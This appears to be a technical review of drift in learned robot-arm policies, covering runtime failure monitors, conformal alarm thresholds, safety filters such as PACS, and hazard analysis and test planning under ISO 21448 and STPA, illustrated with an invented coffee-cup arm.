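Shifted views transfer less well to robot arms. Roughly two numbers describe a car's position in its lane, its sideways offset and its heading, and geometry gives the correction. A gripper and a loose cup need at least twelve, for the position and orientation of each. With five values for each number, there are 25 combinations for the car and about 244 million for the gripper and cup. Shifted views may still help while an open gripper approaches a stationary cup, but once the cup slips, no simple geometric rule gives the right command.

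The point of no return is also harder to predict for a robot arm, because the arm has to touch things. Zhong and colleagues could predict a car's path with a simple model because driving mostly means avoiding contact.

A car at 20 m/s needs 2.5 seconds of hard braking to stop, and a stationary car in a traffic lane can itself be a hazard. A slow robot arm can stop in a fraction of a second, which is usually safe if its gripper is empty and nobody is touching it. But if the arm is holding a tilting cup of hot coffee above someone's hand, or someone's fingers are caught in the gripper, holding still may leave the person in danger.

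## Tests of monitors that detect unfamiliar states

A monitor that detects drift while a robot is working can let the robot stop or call a person before an accident, such as dropping a cup. The monitor runs alongside the policy, turns each observation or prediction into a score, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Most published monitors score how much an observation differs from the training data, how well successive action chunks agree, or how closely the policy's internal features resemble those that preceded earlier failures.

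### What the monitors score

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several scores of unfamiliarity. The simplest sorts the training observations into 64 clusters and measures how far a new observation lies from the nearest cluster centre. Another, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change. The second, $f$, learns to reproduce the output of $g$ on data from successful runs. The score for an observation $o$ is the gap between them,

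$$s(o) = \|f(o) - g(o)\|$$

which is small for familiar observations and usually large for others, because $f$ never learned to match $g$ there. Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, comes from a model that converts observations into random noise. A familiar observation becomes a typical sample of that noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to land far from the centre.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, score the policy's predictions instead. Suppose the policy predicts 16 actions and the robot carries out eight before the next prediction. The last eight actions of one chunk then cover the same moments as the first eight of the next, and on a normal run the two should roughly agree. A single pair can differ harmlessly, since a policy may pass an obstacle on either side. Agia and colleagues therefore sample many chunks each time and measure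 the statistical distance $\hat D_i$ between the overlapping parts of prediction $i$ and prediction $i+1$. The score after $j$ comparisons is the sum

$$\eta_j = \hat D_1 + \hat D_2 + \dots + \hat D_j$$

STAC sums the inconsistency in a policy's actions over a run, which makes slight but persistent jitter visible. It misses a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, so the full system, Sentinel, also sends video of the run to a general-purpose AI model and asks whether the task is progressing.

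*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a failure predictor that learns from failed runs. At every prediction, it passes 6,144 numbers from inside the policy's network to a small network with memory, which outputs a failure score and the likely type of failure, such as grasping or placement. In each failed training run, an annotation marks when the policy made an obvious mistake or stopped making progress. Podolinsky and colleagues found that training should use only the part before that moment. Features recorded afterwards train the network to recognise a cup that has already been dropped, but it needs to recognise that a drop is coming. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG outperformed the best earlier learned method by up to 30% on their measure of early detection.

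### How successful runs set the threshold

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only successful runs. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Run the finished policy and keep $M$ successful runs.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\delta$, such as 5%.
4. Sort the recorded scores from low to high and use the one in position $(M+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up, as the threshold.

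If a new run succeeds under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the $M+1$ scores, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most $\delta$. With 50 runs and $\delta = 5\%$, the threshold is the 49th-lowest score. With ten runs, the number Agia and colleagues used to calibrate their real-robot test, even a threshold at the highest score only limits the false-alarm rate to 1 in 11, about 9%. A 5% limit requires at least 19 runs.

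Scores also rise and fall during a normal task, for example when the gripper closes. Xu and colleagues therefore set the threshold at each moment to the average score at that moment plus a margin. A new successful run stays below this threshold from start to finish with probability at least $1-\delta$. This whole-run bound suits a robot better than a rate per moment, such as the one Li and colleagues measured for their monitor.

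The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. It also holds only on average over the calibration sets a team might have collected. If a team sets the alarm threshold at the highest of ten calibration scores, there is an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) that the monitor's real false-alarm rate is above 20%.

Podolinsky and colleagues' method looks for thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate below one target and the early-detection rate above another, with a chosen level of confidence. It needs failed runs as well as successful ones in the calibration set. On familiar tasks, both targets held every time the method certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of the time for earlier detectors. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of cases. That is still far better than the 0% to 21% for the other detectors,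 but the method does not guarantee the false-alarm rate on new tasks.

As with a new task, the old scores no longer describe normal behaviour after a policy update, because the new version's features and predictions differ. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies failure detectors under changed conditions but keeps the policy fixed throughout detector training, calibration and testing. A team that retrains the policy after every round of human corrections would have to collect new calibration runs each time.

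Successful runs can also be a poor basis for setting the threshold, because a run that nearly injured someone still counts as a success and will be classed as normal.

### How many failures the monitors caught

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on two simulated mobile robots that close a box together. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar box sizes and 41% with changed ones. The researchers also tested Sentinel on ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot that pushes a chair. In the table, false alarms are the percentage of successful runs that triggered an alarm, and the last column is the average time from the start of a run to the alarm.

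| Test | Monitor | Failures detected, % | False alarms, % | Time to alarm, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, familiar sizes | STAC | 100 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Box, familiar sizes | Distance in the policy's image features | 25 | 2 | 16.3 |
| Box, changed sizes | STAC | 99 | 7 | 14.7 |
| Box, changed sizes | Distance in the policy's image features | 100 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Box, changed sizes | STAC and video model | 100 | 10 | 14.3 |
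| Chair, real robot | STAC | 80 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Chair, real robot | Video model | 90 | 0 | 12.9 |
| Chair, real robot | STAC and video model | 100 | 10 | 9.6 |

The distance score shows the difference between unfamiliar and dangerous states most clearly. With changed box sizes, it flagged every run, including the 41% in which the policy succeeded. On familiar boxes, its conformal threshold worked as intended, with 2% false alarms, but it caught only a quarter of the failures. Those failures are the most likely to involve drift, because nothing in the starting scene was unusual. The policy rarely failed on familiar boxes, so the detection rates for them rest on few runs. The real-robot sample is also small. Detecting ten out of ten failures is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

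STAC did much worse when the policy failed without erratic movement. In tests designed to produce such failures, it detected 44% of them. Adding the video model raised this to 93% but also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues got less favourable results over a wider range of tasks. They used four simulated robomimic tasks, with 2,000 runs in each setting, and two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, with 50 runs each. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the percentage of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing would score 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. At 76%, a monitor might miss about a quarter of failures and interrupt about a quarter of successful runs. These averages are also optimistic because they use the best score in each setting,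 chosen after the tests, whereas a team has to choose before deployment.

On the real robot, changed conditions again caused false alarms. When the towel was crumpled or had a new colour, most monitors flagged nearly every run if their thresholds were set from ordinary runs. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but collecting those runs requires knowing the conditions in advance. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successful runs that were flagged were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

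Combining scores can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only when recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are widely scattered. It measures the scatter by its entropy, which stays low when the samples form a few tight groups, such as left and right around an obstacle. FIPER was more accurate and faster than earlier methods across five simulated and real environments. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) instead raises an alarm if either the unfamiliarity of features or the disagreement between chunks crosses its threshold.

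If each score has a 5% false-alarm rate, requiring both to trigger an alarm keeps the combined rate at 5% or less, while accepting either can raise it to 10%. But requiring both misses drift when a policy confidently lifts a leaning cup the same way every time, because its actions are not scattered. It also misses an arm that hovers because the policy lacks memory, since the arm's position is familiar. Accepting either score would catch the leaning cup, but would also raise more alarms on unusual, harmless scenes.

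When failures are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. The cup arm drops two cups in 1,000 runs. A monitor that catches both drops and has a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 52 alarms in those runs, about 50 of them false. People who have to respond to these alarms may soon start to ignore them.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

The times in the table run from the start of the task, so they don't show how long before the failure the alarm came. An alarm at second ten, for example, is too late if the cup fell at second nine. Agia and colleagues state that their method detects failures as they occur and was not designed to predict them. Agia's later thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes the same monitors as detecting impending failures, but showing this would require comparing the alarm times with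 the moment of failure. In two of Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm came as the failure happened, once when a part slipped from the gripper and once when two arms dropped a hammer.

*FailureSpot* (2026) scores each moment of a run as failing or not, which is closer to what a safety team needs. Podolinsky and colleagues go further and count a detection as early only if the alarm comes no later than the annotated failure. But an alarm at the exact moment of failure still counts, and so does one in the first second of a run that goes wrong much later, which may be a coincidence. A safety team could use a stricter test that requires the alarm to precede the failure by at least the time the robot needs to react.

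That reaction time includes the monitor's computation. On one graphics processor, logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC, which needs 256 sampled chunks, took 1.45 seconds. An arm moving at 25 cm per second travels 36 cm in that time. Agia and colleagues describe STAC's added computation as negligible because a processor can sample the chunks in parallel, but Xu and colleagues found it too slow to run on their real robot. The video model in Sentinel took 14 seconds on average to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable for a robot that has stalled but which would be far too slow for a slipping cup. VLA-TuG adds less than a millisecond per step because it reuses features the policy has already computed.

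### Cutting an action chunk short

An alarm doesn't have to stop the robot. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, use one to shorten the execution horizon, so the policy takes in a new observation as soon as a chunk stops working as expected. A small separate network learns from demonstrations how the policy's image features normally change after each action. While the robot carries out a chunk, the monitor compares the predicted change $\Delta \hat Z$ with the change $\Delta Z$ that the camera shows:

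$$E = 1 - \cos(\Delta \hat Z, \Delta Z)$$

The score is 0 if the two changes have the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. The monitor's threshold is the median of the 15 most recent scores plus three times their typical distance from that median. If the score stays above the threshold for five steps, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and the policy predicts a new one. For that prediction only, the method also steers the policy towards actions that should reverse the deviation.

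Pan and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated episodes per method on RoboTwin with the π0.5 policy. The policy succeeded in 65.4% of episodes with a fixed horizon of 50 steps and in 73.1% with the monitor. A fixed horizon of 30, which takes about as much computing time per step as the monitored version, reached 69.4%. Observing the scene more often was therefore enough to achieve about half of the gain. The remaining 3.7 points are a modest benefit of observing at the right moments and steering the new prediction.

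The size of the gain on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, is less certain. For the same policy, with the same baseline of 48.7%, the paper lists 64.4% with the monitor in one comparison and 58.7% in another. In the first comparison, cutting chunks short without steering produced about three quarters of the improvement.

On a real arm, with 180 trials per method, success rose from 55.6% to 73.3%. The largest gain, from 40.0% to 68.3%, was in tasks where a person moved the objects during the run. Ordinary pick-and-place improved from 70.0% to 78.3%, which could be chance with 60 trials. The strongest evidence therefore concerns outside changes rather than the policy's own errors.

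The trigger has no calibrated false-alarm rate, and it may miss a slow deviation because the threshold rises with the score if the score increases gradually over 15 steps. After an alarm, control returns to the same policy, so if that policy's error caused the deviation, its new prediction may be just as bad. Steering helps only to the extent that the small network predicts accurately in the current state, which its demonstrations may not include.

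### Filters that keep the robot on its planned path

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes any that could hurt someone. The usual kind for learned policies, a control barrier function, picks the command closest to the policy's own that still keeps the required distance from a person. If someone reaches across the table, the filter may push the arm sideways. This protects the person's hand but causes drift, because the arm is now somewhere the demonstrators never took it, and the policy may not be able to resume the task.

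Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this with a filter called PACS, which changes the arm's speed but not its path:

1. Convert the action chunk into one smooth, timed movement through all its positions.
2. Compute every place the arm could occupy during the next stretch of this movement and while braking to a halt on the same path.
3. Compute every place the person could reach in that time, given limits on human speed and on measurement error.
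4. If the two regions stay apart, carry out the stretch. For tasks that involve touching a person, the test also passes if the arm's kinetic energy on contact stays below an injury limit.
5. If the test fails, carry out the last braking movement that passed.

The arm starts each stretch of movement only after the filter has verified a way to stop, so it always has one available. The filter can repeat this check up to 1,000 times a second.

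In a sorting task next to a moving person, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with a control barrier function. With 30 runs each, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Recorded gripper positions showed that the control barrier function often pushed the arm outside the region of the training data, while PACS kept it inside. Across three real tasks, the average success rate was almost the same with PACS (80%) as without a filter (79%). The robot broke the safety limits in every run without a filter, for 56% of the time on average, while the researchers recorded no violations with PACS.

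The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence and calls intervention triggered by uncertainty immature. PACS offers a formal guarantee, but only if the measurements of the person and the limits on human speed are correct. Conformal thresholds provide statistical evidence, and the support for VLA-Corrector is empirical. The PACS guarantee also covers a narrower hazard. Its filter follows whatever path the policy outputs, so it would let the arm lift a leaning cup as long as nobody came too close.

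Pausing works with PACS partly because the policy in the real tests received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a stopped arm looked like a single frame from a demonstration. A long image history can cure hovering, but it would give the policy many identical images during a pause. Unless the demonstrations contain similar pauses, the stop may be an unfamiliar state. The policy could also fail to start again, like the stopped cars in Codevilla and colleagues' simulations.

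### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping removes the energy of the arm's movement, but a raised load can still fall. A 2 kg object falling half a metre onto a hand would carry about 10 joules, far above the 0.265 joule limit that the PACS tests used for the gripper hitting a free hand. The comparison is rough, since injury also depends on the object's shape. If the grip is already slipping, holding still does not prevent the fall, and sudden braking may speed it up. A stopped gripper can also keep squeezing trapped fingers, because a limit on kinetic energy does not restrict the force of a gripper at rest.

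The safe response depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. Lowering a raised load onto a clear surface is often safer than holding it in the air. If the gripper has trapped someone's fingers, it needs to open, unless that would drop something on them. Both movements have to work from the off-course state the robot is in when the alarm sounds. That state could also be unfamiliar to a learned policy for lowering loads. A programmed movement avoids that problem but needs a reliable estimate of where the load and the clear surface are.

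These movements also take longer than braking. Lowering a cup by half a metre at 25 cm per second takes two seconds, so an alarm one second before the cup slips would be early enough to stop the arm but too late to put the cup down. Calling a person takes longer still, and the robot has to remain safe until they arrive.

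## A hazard analysis that includes the robot's own drift

A robot can lower a tilting cup safely only if engineers have prepared that movement, and they prepare for the situations in their hazard analysis. In the example below, a robot arm moves a mug of hot coffee from a table to a shelf, and people sometimes reach past the arm. The arm and all its numbers are invented.

### Conditions of the starting scene

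An analyst who looks only at the surroundings might produce this list:

| Condition at the start | Insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet cup | Grip too weak for a slippery surface | Cup slips during the lift | Falling cup, hot coffee |
| Dim light | Poor estimate of the cup's position | Gripper knocks the cup over | Spilled coffee |
| Shelf higher than in the demonstrations | Policy copies the demonstrated height | Cup hits the shelf edge | Falling cup |
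| Hand next to the cup | Policy does not react to hands | Gripper closes on fingers | Crushed fingers |

Each row leads to a sensible measure, such as a lamp over the table or a filter that stops the arm near a hand. With those in place, a scene with a dry cup, good light and nobody in reach looks harmless.

The list includes a falling cup, but not the case where a dry cup falls because the gripper closed a few millimetres off centre. It also entirely omits the hazard that the arm could stray and hit someone standing to the left of the shelf, outside the region it crosses in the demonstrations. The analyst counted this place as safe because they assumed that the arm stays on its usual path.

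Simulations show how often runs that start safely become unsafe. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies on 200 simulated household tasks, such as closing a jar and then moving it. Each task has safety rules separate from its goal, such as that nothing may topple or fall, and a program checks them at every step. The simulator rejects any starting layout that already breaks a rule. In scenes like those in their training data, policies trained on 40 safe demonstrations per task broke a rule in 21% to 42% of the runs in which they touched a relevant object. Of the runs that reached the goal, 6% to 21% included a violation.

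Peng and colleagues also recorded when the first violation happened, as a share of the time left after the robot first touched an object. Policies without training on these tasks, and the weakest trained policy, typically broke a rule within the first 5% of that time. Two stronger policies lasted longer on the tasks with stacked objects. Their median first violations came 25% and 28% of the way through, which can be most of a minute after contact. An analyst could therefore cover most of a weak policy's violations by studying the approach and the first touch, but for a stronger policy, the states that follow contact matter more. The timing alone doesn't establish drift, because a step in the middle of a task can be difficult in itself.

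### Adding the states the arm can reach

To extend the analysis, the analyst goes through the task stage by stage and asks how the arm or the cup could be slightly wrong while the room stays normal.

The categories Li and colleagues used for off-course states make a good checklist. They distinguish four stages (approach, contact, moving and placing) and four kinds of deviation: the wrong target, a wrong pose, lost progress, and a scene the robot has changed. Lost progress would include a cup that slipped out of the gripper, and a changed scene would include a second cup the arm knocked over. Before the three annotators settled the labels by majority vote, they agreed on the stage in about 92% of cases but on the kind of deviation in only about 83%, so a team should define each kind of deviation by something it can measure.

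*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) expresses such definitions as rules about a sequence of events. One rule requires a robot that has grasped an object to hold it stably until release. Another requires a released object to come to rest. In simulation, a program checks the rules against the exact positions and contacts of all objects. A real arm would have to estimate these from its sensors.

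For the cup arm, three deviations might look like this:

| Deviation | Definition | Possible hazard | What produces it | What prevents recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted grasp | The cup leans more than 15° in the gripper | Coffee or the cup falls on a hand | Imprecise aim as the gripper closes | No demonstration of setting the cup down and regrasping it |
| Late release | The arm withdraws while the fingers still hold the cup | The arm pulls the cup off the shelf | The images don't show whether the shelf carries the cup | The arm finishes its action chunk before it takes a new image |
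| Arm off path | The gripper is more than 5 cm outside the demonstrated paths | The arm hits someone who stands beside its usual path | Small steering errors that add up | No demonstration of returning from there |

Peng and colleagues use the same 15° limit for containers that hold liquid. They allow 30° or 45° for other objects, which would be far too much for a full cup.

The last two columns both contain functional insufficiencies, but they need different remedies. A better wrist camera may only reduce the number of tilted grasps, while recordings of a person setting down a leaning cup may only help the arm deal with them. For the late release, recovery demonstrations would help little as long as the arm finishes withdrawing before it looks again, so the team would have to shorten the execution horizon at that moment.

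### How the reading of drift changes the tests

An analyst can enter each deviation in ISO 21448's causal chain in three ways. Drift can be a weakness that an ordinary scene exposes, a trigger for the next error, or a loop in which each error worsens the conditions for the next. For the tilted grasp, the entries and tests are as follows:

| Reading | Entry | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Normal cup, imprecise grasp, cup falls | Repeat the whole task from ordinary starts | How often the cup falls |
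| Trigger | Leaning cup, no learned response, lift continues, cup falls | Start with a cup that already leans in the gripper | How often the arm recovers |
| Loop | Small lean, poor lift, larger lean, and so on | Start with several small leans and measure the angle at each new image | How fast the lean grows and how much time remains |

The weakness reading hardly changes the tests, since a careful team would run the ordinary task anyway. The trigger reading makes the biggest difference because it changes the starting state, which leads to tests that a list of room conditions would never suggest. The loop reading changes what the team measures, and only this reading provides a deadline for an alarm.

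Suppose the cup starts with a lean of 5° and spills at 15°, and the policy takes two images a second. If the lean grows by 20% per image, it reaches 15° after about six images, or three seconds. If it grows by 50%, it takes about 1.4 seconds. Lowering the cup takes two seconds, so a monitor that reacted within a second could prevent the spill in the slower case, but not in the faster one. A success rate would not show this difference, because the cup spills in both cases.

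Not every deviation needs all three entries. An arm that withdraws while still gripping the cup pulls it off the shelf within a fraction of a second, so there is no recovery to test and the weakness reading is enough. Straying off the path usually takes longer, and the loop reading is most useful there because it shows how far the arm can stray before it could hit someone.

### A worked example of the rate

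Let a departure be the moment at which the arm enters one of these off-course states. Suppose the chance of a departure is 0.001 at each of 400 decisions and doesn't depend on the earlier ones. The chance of at least one departure in a run is then

$$1 - 0.999^{400} \approx 0.33$$

Suppose also that the arm fails to get back on course in 20% of the runs with a departure, and that a person is close enough to be hurt in 5% of those. This invented arm is much less reliable than the earlier one that dropped two cups in 1,000 runs. The rate of hazardous events is

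$$0.33 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.0033$$

or about one in 300 runs.

Suppose the team wants fewer than one hazardous event in 1,000 runs. To show this with 95% confidence by running the task, it needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a hazardous event, because $0.999^{3000}$ is just under 0.05. The present arm would almost certainly fail this test, since we would expect about ten hazardous events in 3,000 runs. Even an arm with a true rate of one in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, would pass only 37% of the time.

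The formula also shows two ways to reach the target that a list of room conditions would not reveal. The team could get the arm to recover more often, so that it fails in 6% of the runs with a departure instead of 20%, or cut the chance of a departure at each decision to about a quarter of its present value.

Simulating 3,000 runs is cheap, though it would take about 190 hours on one graphics processor at the speed Peng and colleagues reported. They used 1,326 hours on single graphics processors for 21,000 runs, just under four minutes per run, and many of their tasks take longer than 40 seconds. On a real arm, 3,000 runs would take about 83 hours, with 40 seconds per run and a minute to reset the scene.

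### Starting tests from reached states

Nobody should stand near the arm during these tests, so the team has to measure the 5% separately, for example by observing the kitchen. If that figure is right, the target of one in 1,000 allows unrecovered departures in up to 2% of runs. About 150 runs in a row without an unrecovered departure would be enough to show that the rate is within this limit.

The team can shorten the test further by starting in the states that departures lead to. It saves the state at the first departure of a run, restores it later, and lets the policy continue to the end of the task. Since a third of runs include a departure, the acceptable rate of failed recoveries in these tests is up to 6%. About 50 successful recoveries in a row would show that the arm stays below this limit, and most tests would be shorter than a full run.

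These figures are based on exact values of 33% and 5%. If the team instead estimated those values from 200 ordinary runs and 1,000 spot checks of the kitchen, and wants 95% confidence in the combined result, it needs about 115 clean tests from reached states in addition to the 200 ordinary runs. The simpler method, with full runs and the same spot checks, would take about 240 clean runs. Testing from reached states therefore does not reduce the testing needed in this case, though it shows which deviations the arm cannot handle.

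Starting tests from reached states saves many more runs when departures are rare. Suppose an arm departs in only 1% of runs and the target is one hazardous event in 100,000. With ordinary starts, the team would need about 15,000 clean runs. With starts from reached states, it would need about 150 clean tests, plus perhaps 3,000 ordinary runs to estimate the 1%. The ordinary runs would provide only about 30 different states, though. Restarting from each state five times gives 150 tests, but tests from the same state tend to end alike, so they provide less information than 150 different departures.

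The result also depends on which states the team saves:

- **Only states from failed runs.** The arm gets back on course after most departures, so saving only the failures overstates the danger. In Li and colleagues' simulations, policies recovered from states of their own failed runs in at most 20% of attempts on RoboTwin and in 30% to 72% on LIBERO. If the cup arm recovered in only 20%, the team would put the failure to recover at 80% instead of 20%, and the hazard rate at one in 76 runs instead of one in 300.
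- **Only states that look recoverable.** Li and colleagues dropped states from which their screening policies almost never recovered. Suppose that of 100 departures, 20 end badly, and that no policy could have rescued ten of these. Without those ten, the failure rate falls from 20% to 11%, and the most dangerous states disappear from the test.
- **States that a person sets up.** It is easy to place a cup in the gripper at a neat 10° angle. A real bad grasp may also leave the fingers off centre and the arm moving, which makes recovery harder.
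- **No memory of the run.** In Li and colleagues' tests, a policy starts without the images and actions that led to the state. A policy that relies on its recent history is then missing information that it would have in use, while one that was stuck because of its history may come free.
- **States without people.** A hand that reaches into the camera's view is itself an unfamiliar image. If this makes departures more likely, people will be nearby in more than 5% of the bad runs. At 10%, the hazard rate doubles to one in 150. A dummy hand would let the team check this without putting anyone at risk.

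A team can avoid the first two biases by saving every first departure in ordinary runs, including those from which the arm recovered. Restoring the states precisely is harder. Li and colleagues rebuilt states to within 2 mm, which is a small error for a cup in free space but can determine whether a finger lands inside or outside the rim. A real arm cannot rebuild states that closely.

### What this means for the test plan

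**Each scene needs many test runs.** Peng and colleagues started two runs from the same simulated state with the same random numbers. The first camera images still differed in 39% of pixels, because the simulator's rendering is not fully repeatable. Contact between objects amplified the difference, and the runs had different lengths, though both succeeded. Real cameras and cups vary more. If the cup arm causes a hazardous event in one of 300 runs from an ordinary scene, three runs have about a 1% chance of revealing it. A test report that marks each scene as passed or failed is therefore misleading, and the team should record the number of runs and hazardous events for each scene.

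**The list of reached states is specific to one version of the policy.** Peng and colleagues trained three general-purpose policies further on safe demonstrations and compared each with its earlier version. In all three, violations became rarer among the runs in which the robot touched a relevant object. But the trained policies touched objects in about twice as many runs, so the overall share of runs with a violation fell for only one policy, from 22.3% to 17.5%. It rose for the other two, from 16.7% to 23.8% and from 16.8% to 37.3%. Those two had looked safe before training partly because they touched objects less often. A cup arm that learns to grasp more often will likewise reach more states in which it can tip a cup.

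Different policies also fail in different ways. Huang and colleagues count violations per opportunity, for example per grasp or per release, so that a policy doesn't score well by attempting little. Of their seven policies, OpenVLA had the most collisions, while π0 and π0.5 were weakest at getting things into their containers and keeping them there. After an update, the team can still use the old list of deviations to check that earlier problems have not returned, but it also needs new runs to collect the states that the new version reaches.

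**Testing every starting scene does not cover the states that follow.** The team could test all 500 combinations of ten cups, ten positions and five light levels and still never see a cup that leans by 12°. Each scene can lead to many different runs, and which ones occur depends on the policy. More demonstrations of success may not fill the gap. Peng and colleagues trained one policy on 8, 20, 32 or 40 safe demonstrations per task. In the tasks where a robot puts an object into a drawer or cabinet, safe completion stayed near zero with all four amounts. They suggest adding recordings of near-failures and recoveries, but did not test this.

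A team can't list every state a policy might reach, but it can estimate how much its list is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, does this using the number of kinds of deviation seen exactly once. If six kinds each appeared once in 200 runs, with at most one new kind per run, the next run has about a $6/200 = 3\%$ chance of showing a kind that nobody has seen. If that figure is still high when testing ends, the list isn't ready to support a safety argument. The estimate doesn't measure severity, so even when it is low, an unseen deviation could swing the arm at someone's face.

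Longer tasks need extra care in a hazard analysis. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Huang and colleagues found about 0.03 violations per opportunity in the shortest tasks and about 0.075 in the longest, averaged over five policies. Drift could explain the increase, because later grasps and releases begin in whatever state the earlier ones left behind. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

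### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that might catch drift without any change. It treats a system as a control loop, in which a controller sends commands and receives feedback. An analyst works through these steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a burned hand.
2. Name the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that could lead to those losses, such as hot coffee above a hand in an insecure grip.
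3. Draw the control loop. For the cup arm, the policy sends commands to the motors and receives camera images and joint positions.
4. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe to leave it out, to give it wrongly, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for the wrong length of time.
5. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write requirements that prevent it.

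The fourth step leads to several of the deviations above. The command to lift is unsafe while the cup leans, and the command to withdraw is unsafe before the fingers have opened. An upward movement that stops too soon leaves the cup below the shelf edge. The analyst finds these circumstances by examining the command, so it doesn't matter whether the cup leans because it was wet or because the policy aimed badly. This makes the step clearly better for listing deviations than a search for unusual room conditions.

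Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UniSTPA* that ordinary STPA is too coarse for learned driving systems, because it treats the whole model as one controller and covers only its operation on the road. They extend the method to data collection, training and verification, and to the parts inside the model. They treat a developer's decision about training data as a kind of command, so leaving out a necessary scene becomes an unsafe omission. In their case study of a highway driving function, the developers leave out vehicles that weave between lanes where slip roads join and leave. The analysts trace the omission to causes such as poor modelling of dense traffic, and derive the requirement to build a library of such scenes.

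The same step would work well for the cup arm. The unsafe omission would be "no recordings of a person correcting a leaning cup", its cause might be a rule to delete imperfect demonstrations, and the requirement would be to keep or collect them. Kou and colleagues describe 14 unsafe actions, and the training data gaps in their examples concern ramps, tunnels, bad weather, roadworks and small obstacles, all of them road or traffic conditions. None of their examples concerns a car that is off course because of its own earlier error. The method can cover drift, but only if the analyst thinks to include it.

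Kou and colleagues designed UniSTPA for driving models with separate parts for perception, navigation and planning, but a robot arm often uses one network for everything, so the analysis inside the model may have no separate parts to examine. They rate UniSTPA above four older methods, but this is their own judgement. They did not have separate teams analyse the same system with different methods and compare the hazards found. The case study is also entirely on paper.

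Neither version of STPA estimates how often an unsafe command will occur. Hodge and colleagues also point out that STPA can generate many scenarios, only a small share of which are edge cases. They cite work that searches these scenarios automatically for the critical ones, but it requires a separate model of each application. For the cup arm, a sensible combination would use STPA to find circumstances in which commands are unsafe, ordinary runs to measure how often the arm gets into them, and tests started from states the arm has reached to check whether it gets out.

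### The case that existing SOTIF methods are enough

A defender of current practice could argue that none of this needs a new method. ISO 21448's definition of a triggering condition can already cover states that the system reaches by itself, such as hard cornering. More importantly, the standard doesn't depend on a complete list of triggering conditions. Clause 11 requires developers to evaluate hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified, which a team can do by running the whole system under realistic conditions and counting what goes wrong. A cup that falls on someone's hand because of drift counts the same as one that falls because it was wet. Clause 13 requires monitoring after release, which would pick up drift that the tests missed.

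The defender could add that a separate list of reached states may do harm. It takes time to build, it goes out of date with every new version of the policy, and a long table of deviations can look complete when it isn't. The biases in tests from reached states are hard to measure, whereas ordinary runs sample departures as often as they occur. In the worked example, ordinary runs alone needed less testing than ordinary runs combined with tests from reached states.

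This argument is strong for deciding whether to release a robot. Enough ordinary runs in realistic conditions are better evidence than any calculation from separately estimated parts, and a team that has time to do them should. For the cup arm and a target of one in 1,000, the 83 hours are feasible. At one in 100,000, the same calculation gives about 300,000 runs, which would take a single arm almost a year of work around the clock for each version of its policy.

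Counting hazardous events also does little to show the team what to fix. After 3,000 runs, the team would have about ten such events from ordinary scenes, and it would find nothing to change in a list of room conditions. The same recordings would include about 990 runs with a departure, and in about 200 of them the arm did not recover. The extra analysis is mostly labelling data the team already has. ISO 21448 permits this work but doesn't prompt teams to do it.

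The argument for existing methods would be much stronger if simulators could supply the missing runs, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Peng and colleagues compared three policies in simulation and on a real arm, in 12 matched settings with 30 runs each. Success rates in simulation and on the real arm had a correlation of 0.91, but for the share of runs with a safety violation, the correlation was 0.09. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared on the real arm, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but not at the predicted rates. The comparison is small, the real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a person judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones, all of which would weaken the correlation. Until someone gets a better result, 3,000 clean runs in a simulator are evidence only that the simulated arm is safe, and the team still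 has to measure how often the real one violates safety limits.
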